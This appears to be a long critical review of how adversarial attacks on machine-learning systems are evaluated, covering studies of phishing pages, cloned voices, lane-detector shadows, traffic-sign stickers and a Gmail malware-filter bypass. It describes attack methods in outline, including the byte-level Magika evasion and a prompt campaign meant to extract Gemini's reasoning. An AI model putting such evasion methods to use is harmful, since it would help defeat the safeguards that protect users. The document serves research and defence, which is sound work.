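GPT-4o ranked the attacks in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. But on average it rated AdvPP's images as real, and people did not. If GPT-4o flags an attack's images, people will probably notice them too, so the researcher can skip the human study. If it doesn't flag them, the researcher still needs human ratings, and imperceptibility is most in doubt for these attacks. A newer model might do better, but someone would have to check it against human ratings first.

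The automatic scores did worse. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, and NCF, the attack that people found most obvious, came first. AdvPP came second to last. This may be partly because the attacks produced different numbers of images. One of the eight scores, the Fréchet distance, compares the whole set of altered images with the set of real ones and tends to be larger for small sets. NCF produced about 2,700 images and AdvPP 241, and the ranking by Fréchet distance closely follows the number of images.

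Comparing individual images avoids this problem. The researchers tried 15 scores that compare an altered image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS, and none tracked human ratings reliably across the six attacks. This is partly because many images had very few ratings. NCF's 1,839 images had about 3,000 ratings in total, an average of fewer than two each, and no score could predict such noisy averages well. AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, but TOPIQ's correlation with them was still only 0.10.

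### Worn signs and altered faces

Attack papers usually contain a much smaller rating study, often a few paragraphs long. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) had eight participants label single images as original or modified. *IAP* (2025) showed pairs of images to 28 participants, all with a machine learning background. They identified its nearly invisible patch in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an older patch. Experts should be harder to fool than most people, which strengthens the result. But they could also answer that both images looked clean, and after seeing a series of obvious patches, they may have given that answer whenever they were unsure. Requiring them to choose one image would have shown whether they noticed anything.

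In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that imitates rust, cracks, dirt and peeling paint on traffic signs. They asked 32 people aged 23 to 35, 17 of them with a background in computer vision, to rate ten groups of images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each group contained a real sign and three attacked ones, in random order and without labels. Real signs averaged 4.17, signs with imitation wear 3.66, signs attacked with laser light 2.17, and signs attacked with shadows 1.66.

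The study by Irshad and colleagues is good evidence that simulated wear looks more natural than lasers or shadows, but it does not establish their conclusion that the attack closely matches the realism of real signs. Their Friedman test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, but it checks for any difference among the four kinds of image, and the lasers and shadows alone could produce that result. It cannot show that signs with simulated wear and real signs look alike. The gap between those two was 0.51 points, two and a half times SCOOTER's margin on a scale of the same length. To find out whether simulated wear passes for real wear, the researchers would need to compare it with signs that weather and traffic have damaged.

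Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, ran a more careful study. Their method alters the lighting and fine detail of a portrait so that face-swapping software cannot copy the person's identity. With ethics approval, 72 people did a practice round and then viewed the images in the same room, on the same monitor. Each person rated 25 original portraits and 25 altered by each of three attacks. They saw each image for two seconds, then had ten seconds to score it from 1 (certainly no artefacts) to 5 (strong artefacts everywhere). The researchers rotated the images so that every four participants covered all 400.

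Participants gave a score of 4 or 5 in 34.5% of ratings for the new method, 61.1% and 74.1% for the two older ones, and 7.4% for untouched portraits. The controlled display and the large number of ratings make this strong evidence that the new method is less noticeable than the other two. But the ratings contradict Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that it has "minimal impact on image quality". A score of 4 meant strong artefacts that affect the quality of the image, and participants gave portraits altered by the new method a 4 or 5 nearly five times as often as the originals. That might be acceptable to somebody protecting a holiday photograph but not to an attacker who must avoid suspicion.

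These studies used different questions, scales, viewing times and comparison images, so a reader cannot rank their attacks against one another. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports the same problem with attacks on self-driving cars. To address it, the paper provides a shared dataset of human ratings and eye movements, and a program trained to predict how natural an attack looks.

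### Raters who know what to look for

Participants in a rating study know that some images are altered. Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", explained what alterations look like, and offered a leaderboard for the best scores. Half of the images were altered. A guard watching a door has other things to do and may see thousands of ordinary visitors before one wears printed glasses, so he will probably notice less than a rater.

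When raters know to look for an attack, a study where they miss it is more convincing than one where they spot it. In the first study for *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, participants had to label images as clean or altered, and they missed 58% of the altered ones at the higher strength. People who are not looking for alterations would presumably miss more. An attack that raters do spot may still get past a busy observer. Physical attacks are harder to judge from pictures on a screen, because a guard who meets someone wearing adversarial glasses can see the glasses from several angles and ask about them.

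Noticing something odd also has little value when false alarms are common. Suppose that one portrait in a thousand is altered, and that a moderator scores portraits at the rates in Lyu and colleagues' study and flags every one she scores 4 or 5. She would flag more than 200 untouched portraits for every altered one, and would soon have good reason to ignore her suspicions. Ratings don't measure whether she would still act on them.

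## Studies in which a person must be deceived or fail to step in

Some attacks work only if a person does what the attacker wants, beyond failing to notice the attack. A phishing page, a fake website that collects passwords, fails unless a visitor types one in. A phone call in a cloned voice fails unless the listener follows the instructions, and a false lane marking fails unless the driver leaves the steering to the car. If a model also checks the page, the voice or the road, the attacker has to get past both the model and the person.

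### Two obstacles and one probability

The chance of getting past both is

P(both fooled) = P(model fooled) × P(person fooled | model fooled)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor covers only the attacks that the model let through, and people may find those easier or harder to spot than attacks in general.

Suppose a phisher makes 50 pages with light alterations and 50 with heavy ones. The filter misses more of the heavily altered pages, but those pages also look odder to visitors. Assume that, within each group, the filter's errors are independent of the visitors' errors.

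| | Light alterations | Heavy alterations | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses the page | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Visitor believes the page | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both | 8% | 18% | 13% |

A researcher who tested the filter on one sample of these pages and visitors on another would find a rate of 50% both times. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, nearly twice the true figure of 13%. The product can also be too low. If visitors instead believed 20% of the light pages and 80% of the heavy ones, both rates would be 50%, but 37% of attempts would succeed. In general, the joint probability can be as high as the smaller of the two rates and as low as their sum minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative). With two rates of 50%, it can be anything from 0% to 50%.

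The remedy is to run every page through the filter first and then show people the pages that passed. If researchers also showed them some pages the filter caught, they could measure how strongly the filter's mistakes are linked to people's mistakes.

### Phishing pages that passed a filter

In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. They then altered phishing pages by adding a row of small images at the bottom, putting typos in the text, making the contents of the password box visible, or changing the background picture. They kept only pages that got past the detector. They also used 28 pages by real attackers that had got past a security company's commercial detector. These pages had features such as blurred or cropped logos.

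The team recruited 470 people in the United States through an online platform and split them into two equal groups. Everyone judged 15 screenshots, each for a different well-known brand, on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Seven of the screenshots showed genuine pages. The first group's other eight showed unaltered phishing pages, while the second group's showed one page with each laboratory alteration and four pages by real attackers. This gave 7,050 responses.

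| Type of page | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Genuine, first group | 86% |
| Genuine, second group | 88% |
| Phishing, unaltered | 51% |
| Phishing, altered (all types) | 62% |
| Typos | 85% |
| Footer images, visible password or new background | 50% to 56% |
| Pages by real attackers | 63% |

Altered pages were easier to recognise overall, but almost all of the 11-point gap comes from two types. Pages made by real attackers account for about 6 points and pages with typos for about 4. The other three alterations together add less than 1 point.

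The size of a visual change was a poor guide to what made people suspicious. A new background alters far more pixels than a few wrong letters. Yet only 3 of the 89 usable comments on pages with a new background mentioned it, while 69 of the 93 comments on pages with typos mentioned the typos. Even people who correctly called a page phishing usually gave reasons unrelated to the alteration, unless it was in the text.

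Yuan and colleagues conclude that three of their four alterations deceive people about as well as ordinary phishing does. Their best estimates support this, but they tested for a difference, not equivalence. Their figures for the visible password are consistent with recognition up to 11 points higher than for unaltered pages. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because their statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between individual pages, and each laboratory alteration appeared on only 15 pages.

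The result for real attackers' pages is harder to interpret because these pages covered only eight of the brands and had no unaltered versions for comparison. People may have recognised them more often because the attackers were careless rather than because of whatever got the pages past the detector.

An alteration helps a phisher if it increases the share of phishing pages that get past both the detector and the person. The detector missed 2% of unaltered phishing pages, and people accepted 49% of such pages, so about 1% would get past both if the two are independent. People accepted 15% of the pages with typos. Under the same assumption, typos would help the phisher if more than about 7% of those pages got past the detector. The paper doesn't give an evasion rate for each alteration, so the actual share that would get past both is unknown.

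A page that deceives 15% of its visitors can still collect many passwords if the filter lets it reach thousands of people. This counts against the paper's suggestion that a page the filter misses is not a problem if users easily detect it.

Participants also judged a page slightly less accurately if they visited the brand's real website at least sometimes. For a page that half of people judge correctly, the difference is about four percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the reason. A study that recruited people who rarely use the brand might underestimate how many of the brand's customers an attacker would deceive.

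To claim from these results that an attack works in the real world, researchers would also need to know what people do on a live page. The participants saw screenshots without web addresses and could not click on anything. A visitor who thinks a page is probably genuine may still decide not to log in.

### Cloned voices in 2021

Synthetic speech has to sound like a particular person to software, to listeners or to both. An adversarial audio example instead adds a disturbance that misleads a model but means nothing to a human listener. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) tested cloned voices on both machines and people, using free programs that needed less than five minutes of recorded speech. They called their results conservative because systems trained on larger private datasets would probably do better. The percentages below therefore describe free software in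 2021, not current voice cloning.

The team tested three commercial products with the more successful of two cloning programs.

| Product | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure speaker recognition | 40 native English speakers from two datasets, 10 cloned phrases each | Accepted 29.5% of phrases from one dataset and 21.5% from the other; accepted at least one phrase for 62.5% of speakers |
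| WeChat voice login | 14 volunteers' own accounts, 6 cloned logins each | Let 9 of the 14 clones in at least once; an average of 1.33 of the 6 logins worked |
| Amazon Alexa voice profiles | 14 volunteers, 7 cloned commands each | Obeyed 62% of commands, and at least two for every volunteer |

For Azure and WeChat, the attack succeeded for a much higher share of speakers than of attempts, because one success in several tries was enough to count a speaker. Some voices were evidently much easier to clone than others. If every phrase had had the same independent chance of about 25% of being accepted, Azure would have accepted at least one phrase for about 95% of speakers, compared with 62.5% in the test. In one of the two datasets, Azure accepted 47% of phrases in cloned women's voices and 8% in cloned men's voices.

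These tests show that the attack can work against each product, but the success rates depend on the test conditions. WeChat users log in by reading out a personal eight-digit number, which the volunteers gave to the researchers but a real attacker would have to obtain. Alexa sometimes accepted a different person's voice too, so some of the 62% may be due to weak protection from the voice profiles rather than the quality of the clones.

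To test people, Wenger and colleagues first ran an online survey of 200 native English speakers in the United States. Participants heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person had spoken both. The table shows their answers for pairs in which one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker's voice.

| Speaker | Same person | Not sure | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
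| Unfamiliar | 17.3% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| Heard for 30 to 120 seconds beforehand | 18.5% | 31.2% | 50.3% |
| Famous | 4.1% | 16.0% | 79.9% |

The team summarises this as an accuracy of about 50% for unfamiliar voices and nearly 80% for familiar ones. Participants had three possible answers, and only 17% said that the unfamiliar speaker and the clone were the same person, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that they were guessing. The team counted "not sure" as a success for the attacker. An unsure listener might comply with a caller or might hang up, so the share that the clone deceived could be anywhere from 17% to 50%. The only famous speakers were Donald Trump and Michelle Obama, whose voices most Americans have heard for years, so the result may not apply to the voice of a colleague or a grandchild.

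In the second study, 14 students from the researchers' own computer science department each joined a video call about speech recognition with two interviewers, who kept their cameras off. One interviewer spoke normally. The other played clips of a clone of their own voice, which asked the student a question, told them to open a website and requested their student ID number. All 14 students complied.

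The students' compliance does not prove that they believed the voice. One said afterwards that it was obviously fake, but that they had kept quiet because of their experience with other deception studies. Another thought that commenting on the voice would be insulting. The paper says that only four students thought something was off, but it quotes doubts from five. Ten of the 14 had heard in advance that the second interviewer was unwell, and seven of them said that this excuse had settled any concerns.

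The interview was also a weak test of impersonation. Half of the students did not know the cloned interviewer's voice at all, so for them the clone only had to sound human. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, a result of 14 out of 14 would be consistent with a refusal rate of up to 19%.

Still, the interview measured what people did, which is closer to an attacker's goal than a survey answer. Both studies used the same voice-cloning program. Half of the survey participants rejected the clone of an unfamiliar speaker when comparing it with a recording, but nobody challenged the clone in the interview call. The students said they were more trusting because a real interviewer was present and the invitation came from their own department. The chance of fooling a person can therefore depend as much on the situation as on the quality of the fake.

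### Drivers who should take over

Some cars keep themselves in their lane but require the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. An attack on such a car works only if the software makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it in time. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes an attack that uses a roadside canopy with two slots. The canopy casts a shadow, and sunlight through the slots forms bright stripes that the software detects as lane markings.

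To find out whether drivers would notice, the researchers showed recordings of simulated drives to 60 people with driving licences. They told participants the study was about driving videos in different weather, and asked them to press the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. The researchers revealed the real purpose at the end and excluded anyone who had already guessed it.

Participants missed the stripes in 85% of trials on a wet road and 80% on a clear day. (The abstract gives an overall figure of 83.6% without showing how it follows from these two.) But participants also pressed the key for other reasons. In clear-day videos, they pressed it in about 20% of trials with the stripes and 14% of trials without any attack, so in many of the 20% they may not have noticed the stripes.

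The researchers take the similarity between 80% and 86% as a sign that people cannot easily tell the stripes from ordinary light. With 60 people, however, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −7 to +19 points, if the trials are independent. The two figures also seem to cover different lengths of time. For the attack videos, the researchers counted key presses only while the stripes were visible, but for the control videos they describe counting any press. Counting presses over equally long periods would probably lower the 14% press rate for the control videos and widen the gap.

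The bigger problem is that the videos tested whether people saw the stripes, not whether they would have taken the wheel. The simulator's own autopilot drove the car, not the lane-keeping software that the attack misleads. A real driver who overlooks the stripes may still feel the car veer and steer back. But the participants only had to look for problems, on an empty road at 8 to 10 kilometres an hour, while a driver in traffic would have less time and more distractions. The first difference makes the attack look more dangerous than it is, and the second makes it look less dangerous, so the 80% to 85% figure does not estimate how often drivers would fail to step in.

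The results for the software and for people may also be linked. In a test on a miniature road, brighter stripes misled the lane-keeping software sooner, and brighter stripes are presumably easier for people to see. To measure the probability that both the software and the driver fail, researchers could put people in a driving simulator with working controls, run the vulnerable software on the same scene, and count how often the car leaves its lane before the driver corrects it. Comparing these drives with ones in which the car drifts for an ordinary reason would show whether the attack makes drivers slower to respond.

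### What a warning changes

Priming means giving participants information beforehand that affects what they look for. The three projects used it very differently. Yuan and colleagues wanted to estimate how well people can do at their best, so they told all participants that the study was about detecting phishing and made more than half of the pages fake. Participants in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* knew that something might be abnormal but not what it would be.

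Wenger and colleagues tested the effect by running two versions of their survey, one of which mentioned fake speech in its title and instructions. Participants who read that version were more sceptical of the clones. The two groups' answers differed significantly for all but one of the unfamiliar speakers and all but one of the briefly familiar ones. Of the two famous speakers, they differed significantly only for Trump. In the interviews, the story about the ill colleague primed people in the opposite direction by giving them an innocent explanation for a strange voice.

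A warning can improve people's ability to tell fakes from genuine items, or it can just make them more willing to call anything fake. A standard measure of ability alone is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of fakes that people recognise, and F is the share of genuine items that they wrongly call fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with z(0.5) equal to 0. In the first phishing group, H was 0.51 and F was 0.14, which makes d′ about 1.1. A more suspicious group with the same d′ might recognise 70% of the phishing pages, but it would also reject about 28% of the genuine ones. The rise from 51% to 70% alone would therefore not show that the warning had made people better at telling phishing pages from genuine ones.

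The second phishing group had a d′ of about 1.5, so its higher recognition rate came from seeing altered pages that were easier to tell from genuine ones, not from greater suspicion.

Priming makes the ranking of the attacks uncertain, as well as the percentages. Someone searching for signs of fraud reads the text closely and finds the typos, but a customer in a hurry may miss them. Without a warning, the recognition rate for typos might fall far below 85%, and typos might then be nearly as effective as the other alterations.

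Yuan and colleagues criticise an earlier phishing study by Draganovic and colleagues for not telling participants what the exercise was about, because this may make the answers unreliable. The concern is reasonable for a questionnaire, since a person who doesn't know that a question is about fraud may answer it as a question about design. It is weaker when researchers record behaviour, such as whether somebody opens a link, because participants don't have to interpret a question.

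### Realism and consent

The most realistic test is one that participants don't know about, but people cannot consent to an experiment they don't know is happening. Even people who agree to take part have not fully consented if the researcher has misled them about the experiment's purpose. *Informed consent*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, notes that researchers often withhold information because knowing the purpose might change how people behave.

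In the United States, an ethics review board can allow deception under certain conditions. Deception changes one or more of the basic elements of informed consent, so the board must agree to waive or alter the usual requirements, according to William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, though some low-risk research is exempt. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* requires that the study involve no more than minimal risk and that the change to the consent procedure not adversely affect participants. *Deceiving subjects*, an article for people who run clinical research, adds that the work must be impracticable without deception. The researcher must explain why the question is important enough to justify deception and why a method without it would not answer the question. Participants must also be able to withdraw their data afterwards.

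Oregon State University also considers deception generally unacceptable if the participant might have declined after hearing the true purpose. This is difficult to judge in advance, but researchers could describe the whole study, including the deception, to a separate group of similar people and ask whether they would have taken part. If many say no, the researchers need another design.

All three projects had review board approval and gave up some realism to keep the risk low. The phishing team showed screenshots so that nobody could give away a real password, and the drivers watched videos instead of travelling in a car under attack. In the voice study, the board did not let the researchers ask for anything more personal than a student ID number. One student said the information wasn't sensitive enough to worry about, while another said they would have handed over a bank account number.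 The study cannot show which reaction is more common, and a review board is unlikely to approve an experiment that tests this with real bank details.

Researchers who deceive people normally debrief them afterwards by explaining what happened, repairing any harm and asking for consent to use the data. *Deceiving subjects* expects researchers to submit a script for the debriefing and to check that the participant has understood it. But *Bit by Bit* reports some debate over whether debriefing is right in field experiments, where it may itself cause harm. Someone who deletes a fake phishing email from researchers may never think of it again. A debriefing would tell her that she was part of an experiment she never agreed to. Someone who clicked on the link would also learn that she fell for it. Without a debriefing, however, neither person can object or withdraw her data.

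A compromise is to ask people whether they would accept an unannounced test at some point in the next few months. Those who agree consent to being deceived without knowing when or how. The effect of the warning may wear off before the test, but the people who agree may be more confident or more interested in security than those who refuse.

Deception can also make later studies less reliable. The student who recognised the cloned voice kept quiet because of earlier deception studies. A department that recruits repeatedly from the same few hundred students will eventually have participants who expect a trick, and their reactions will be weak evidence of how unsuspecting people would react.

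## Tests on deployed products and records of actual attacks

A deployment claim needs more than a trial with many varied wearers, because a product includes more than the model that the attack fools. For example, a door with face recognition may call a guard after three failed tries. If a stranger's printed glasses fail because the frames fit his face badly, the second and third tries add little to his chance of getting in, and each failure makes the guard more likely to look. The claim also requires that an attacker would choose the glasses over a borrowed key card.

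Some of the trials described so far used real products. Leonenkova and colleagues tried their patches on a commercial camera, and Wenger and colleagues played cloned voices to Azure, WeChat and Alexa. Neither team could say whether a competitor's product would have given the same result.

### Road signs and four cars

Many new cars have a camera that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues asked in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) whether published attacks work across products. They borrowed or rented four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and tested three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign.

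The team could not inspect the cars' software, so it used two public detection models to compute the stickers and relied on the effect carrying over to the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph signs, making five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two public models gave 30 combinations, and the team made three drives for each. Every car read the unaltered signs on every run. The table compares the results with the rates in the original papers for attacks carried over from one research model to another.

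| Attack | Success on research models | Success on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% (3 of 30 runs) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% (3 of 30 runs) |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% (0 of 30 runs) |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% |

No driver would experience the 6.7% success rate, because all six successes in the 90 runs came from one car's stop-sign display. Two combinations worked on all three of their runs, and the other 28 never worked. Since repeating a combination always gave the same result, the 90 runs provide no more evidence than 30 independent ones, and those come from only four cars. A researcher who tested only one car could have reported either a reliable attack or a complete failure, depending on the car.

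Success rates on research models also did not predict which attack would work best on commercial systems. FTE was the strongest attack on research models but had no effect on any of the four cars, although its original paper had reported success against a car of an unnamed model. RP2 was the weakest on research models, but one version hid a stop sign from a commercial system in all three trials. A product can therefore be easier to fool than the research models were.

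Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.7% may come from a change of measure. The original papers mostly scored single video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. They also had to rebuild all three attacks, because nobody had published the code. On the models the attacks were designed for, two of the rebuilt versions scored within three points of the originals and the third did much better (84.5% against 60.5%), so poor copies probably don't explain the drop. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), divide feasibility into whether an attack can be rebuilt in this way and whether a malicious person could carry it out in real surroundings.

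The traffic-sign team suggests that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low rate. The team showed the cars a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. If a car remembers a sign after one glimpse, an attack that hides the sign has to work every time, like dodging a camera that takes many frames, while a fake sign, like impersonation, has to work only once. When the team counted earlier hiding attacks as successful only if they worked at every moment, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

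But this explanation does not fit the four cars well. The team tried six combinations on the car without a memory, and all six failed. Both successful combinations worked against a car that remembered signs. Other differences between the products and the research models must matter too.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every sale by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four of them. Without the fifth brand, which the paper keeps anonymous, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, assuming that all of a brand's cars read signs in the same way. The team drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. This gave the camera about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with four or five seconds at 25 mph, so the stickers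 might work more often in traffic, although a driver whose display stays blank can still see the stop sign.

### A malicious file sent through Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware filter. They recruited no participants, had permission from Google's Gmail team, and sent files only to accounts they controlled.

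Gmail first checks an attachment for signs of known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify the file type so that Gmail can pass the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the malicious part. Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file.

Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so the researchers had white-box access to one part of a product in use. Their program found the bytes that most influenced Magika's output, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated the process. It changed only bytes that the file didn't need, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify the file in 90% of cases across seven common file types.

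Nasr and colleagues report only one proof of concept against Gmail as a whole, so this figure is not a success rate against Gmail. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed and altered it to fool both Magika and older tools that identify file types. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the message.

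One delivery is enough to show that the attack can get past the product. The claim would have been stronger with a result for the same PDF with its file extension removed and its bytes unchanged, which would show how much the 13-byte trick contributed, but the researchers give none. The attack also depends on the recipient opening an attachment with no file extension. The file opens normally on Ubuntu 22, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension. Only a deception study could show how often that would work.

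As a defence, the researchers first retrained Magika from a different random starting point. This cut the success rate of attacks built on the public version and limited to ten bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover most of the loss by training several substitute models. A better defence scrambled the bytes with a secret key before they reached the model. Even an attacker with 512 substitute models then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail, so the 90% success rate applies to a version of Magika that Gmail no longer uses.

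### The case that attackers use simpler means

The people who attacked these products were researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from academia, Meta and the security company Norton argue that actual attackers use simple tactics to subvert machine learning systems. An attacker can calculate a gradient to find which small changes, such as those to the colours of the printed glasses, push a model towards a wrong answer.

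Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The rest included tricks that fraudsters have used for decades.

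PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes case records collected by the US research organisation MITRE, lists how often each trick appeared. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 times), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). The tricks defeated the part of the system that compares logos, but other parts still caught the pages.

Facebook's spam filter shows why a single weak model may not help an attacker much. The filter has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods, and the top layers stop anyone who sends large numbers of test messages. Its response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may never learn which part of the system reacted, or even that a model was involved.

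The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, which would favor the slower team. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the computation is cheap and the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common.

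This is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often sufficient. It is weaker evidence that no attackers compute gradients, because the team's 9,000 phishing pages were ones that left the detector uncertain. Some computed attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, and those might be among the 9,000. The sample would exclude pages from an attacker who continued until the detector was confident that the page was genuine.

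Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful in their text than in their title. They write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could detect it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites their finding while acknowledging that the original work did not focus on such systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to argue that most defences against these attacks require too many resources for what they achieve. That citation adds no evidence from after the 2022 search, but the 2026 paper has better arguments of its own, such as that outsiders cannot query a company's intrusion detector.

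### What practitioners say about access

Another way to judge whether attackers would use a method is to check whether they could get the access it requires. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry about who can see or change a system's training data, submit inputs to the model and see its answers. They compared the replies with what six common types of attack require.

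All six were possible somewhere in the sample, but research papers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. Organisations generally either let outsiders both query a model and see its output, or allow neither. Research on black-box evasion attacks tended to assume more queries than the practitioners' systems would allow.

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts, so the shares may not hold for industry as a whole. The answers also describe the access that companies intend to give. Gmail did not let anyone inspect its filter, but anyone could download the same file-type model. Attackers can also sometimes send large numbers of queries. Google identified a campaign of over 100,000 prompts in which attackers tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy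 it. Google says it recognised the attack in real time, which supports the view that heavy querying attracts attention.

Grosse and colleagues also cite earlier reports in which practitioners describe real evasion attacks. These reports are consistent with the argument about gradients, because a spammer can evade a model without computing gradients, by misspelling a word until the message gets through.

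### Eight supposedly real cases

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) re-examined eight attacks that others had presented as real or practical. Most came from ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems. The paper excluded cases that relied on human effort alone and checked the rest against six objections, for example that the attacker had an easier route or that ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack.

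| Case | Who was behind it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to pass Cylance's antivirus program | Outsiders who told the company | No confirmed criminal use |
| Copying a translation service | Academics | Building a new one would be about as easy |
| A face recognition company's data and code left open online | Outsiders who found the leak | No confirmed attack on the model |
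| Printed sticker worn on a hat | Academics | The sticker draws attention to the wearer |
| Copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, used to evade the original | Outsiders who told the company | Other layers of the filter still worked |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax platform | Criminals | Stronger identity checks would have largely prevented it |
| Google's claim that Bing copied its search results | Microsoft, which disputed the claim | None, but it required no machine learning |
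| Sound that defeats speaker verification | Academics | It seems to need a known room and distance |

Only the tax fraud and the dispute over search results involved anyone other than researchers and people reporting a weakness, and neither used a computed pattern like those printed on glasses or shirts. Some of the objections to these cases are weaker than they seem. A fingerprint check might have prevented the tax fraud, but the fraud was still a real attack because it succeeded. And when an outsider reports a weakness, a criminal may already have found it.

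Raff and colleagues also classify white-box evasion as generally impractical, because someone who knows that much about a company's systems probably has easier ways to do harm. They make an exception for products that customers can take apart at home, and a published model is an even clearer case. Gmail is a counterexample to their general claim because it uses Magika, which Google published, giving everyone that knowledge.

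The frequency of attacks matters to a company because a model that resists them usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the hardened model treats attacks like any other input, and that all errors cost the same. Hardening the model is then worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than

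*z* = *A* · *p*

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, a defence is justified only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. If attacks occur in one input out of 10,000, that limit falls to about 0.01 points. But a successful fraud usually costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs a hundred times as much, the limit for the rarer attacks rises to about 0.94 points, so a defence can be worthwhile even against an attack that seldom appears in the records.

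### Face recognition fraud on record

The tax fraud is the best-documented criminal attack on face recognition in these collections. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market and used them to pass a government platform's identity check. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* adds that they generated a video and fed it to the service through a virtual camera app.

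The system failed to establish that a living person was in front of a camera. The recognition model may even have worked correctly, since the video showed the features of the person whose identity the fraudsters had taken. Nobody wore an adversarial pattern, and a trial of printed glasses would not have revealed this weakness, however many people took part.

Later accounts also exaggerate the case. The newspaper reported that the fake tax invoices had a value of US$76.2 million, which is not the same as the amount stolen with them. PromptRiskDB states that two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", and a MITRE fact sheet (2023) describes losses of over $77 million through "an adversarial attack". Readers who know adversarial attacks from research papers would probably picture something quite different from a video made with bought photographs.

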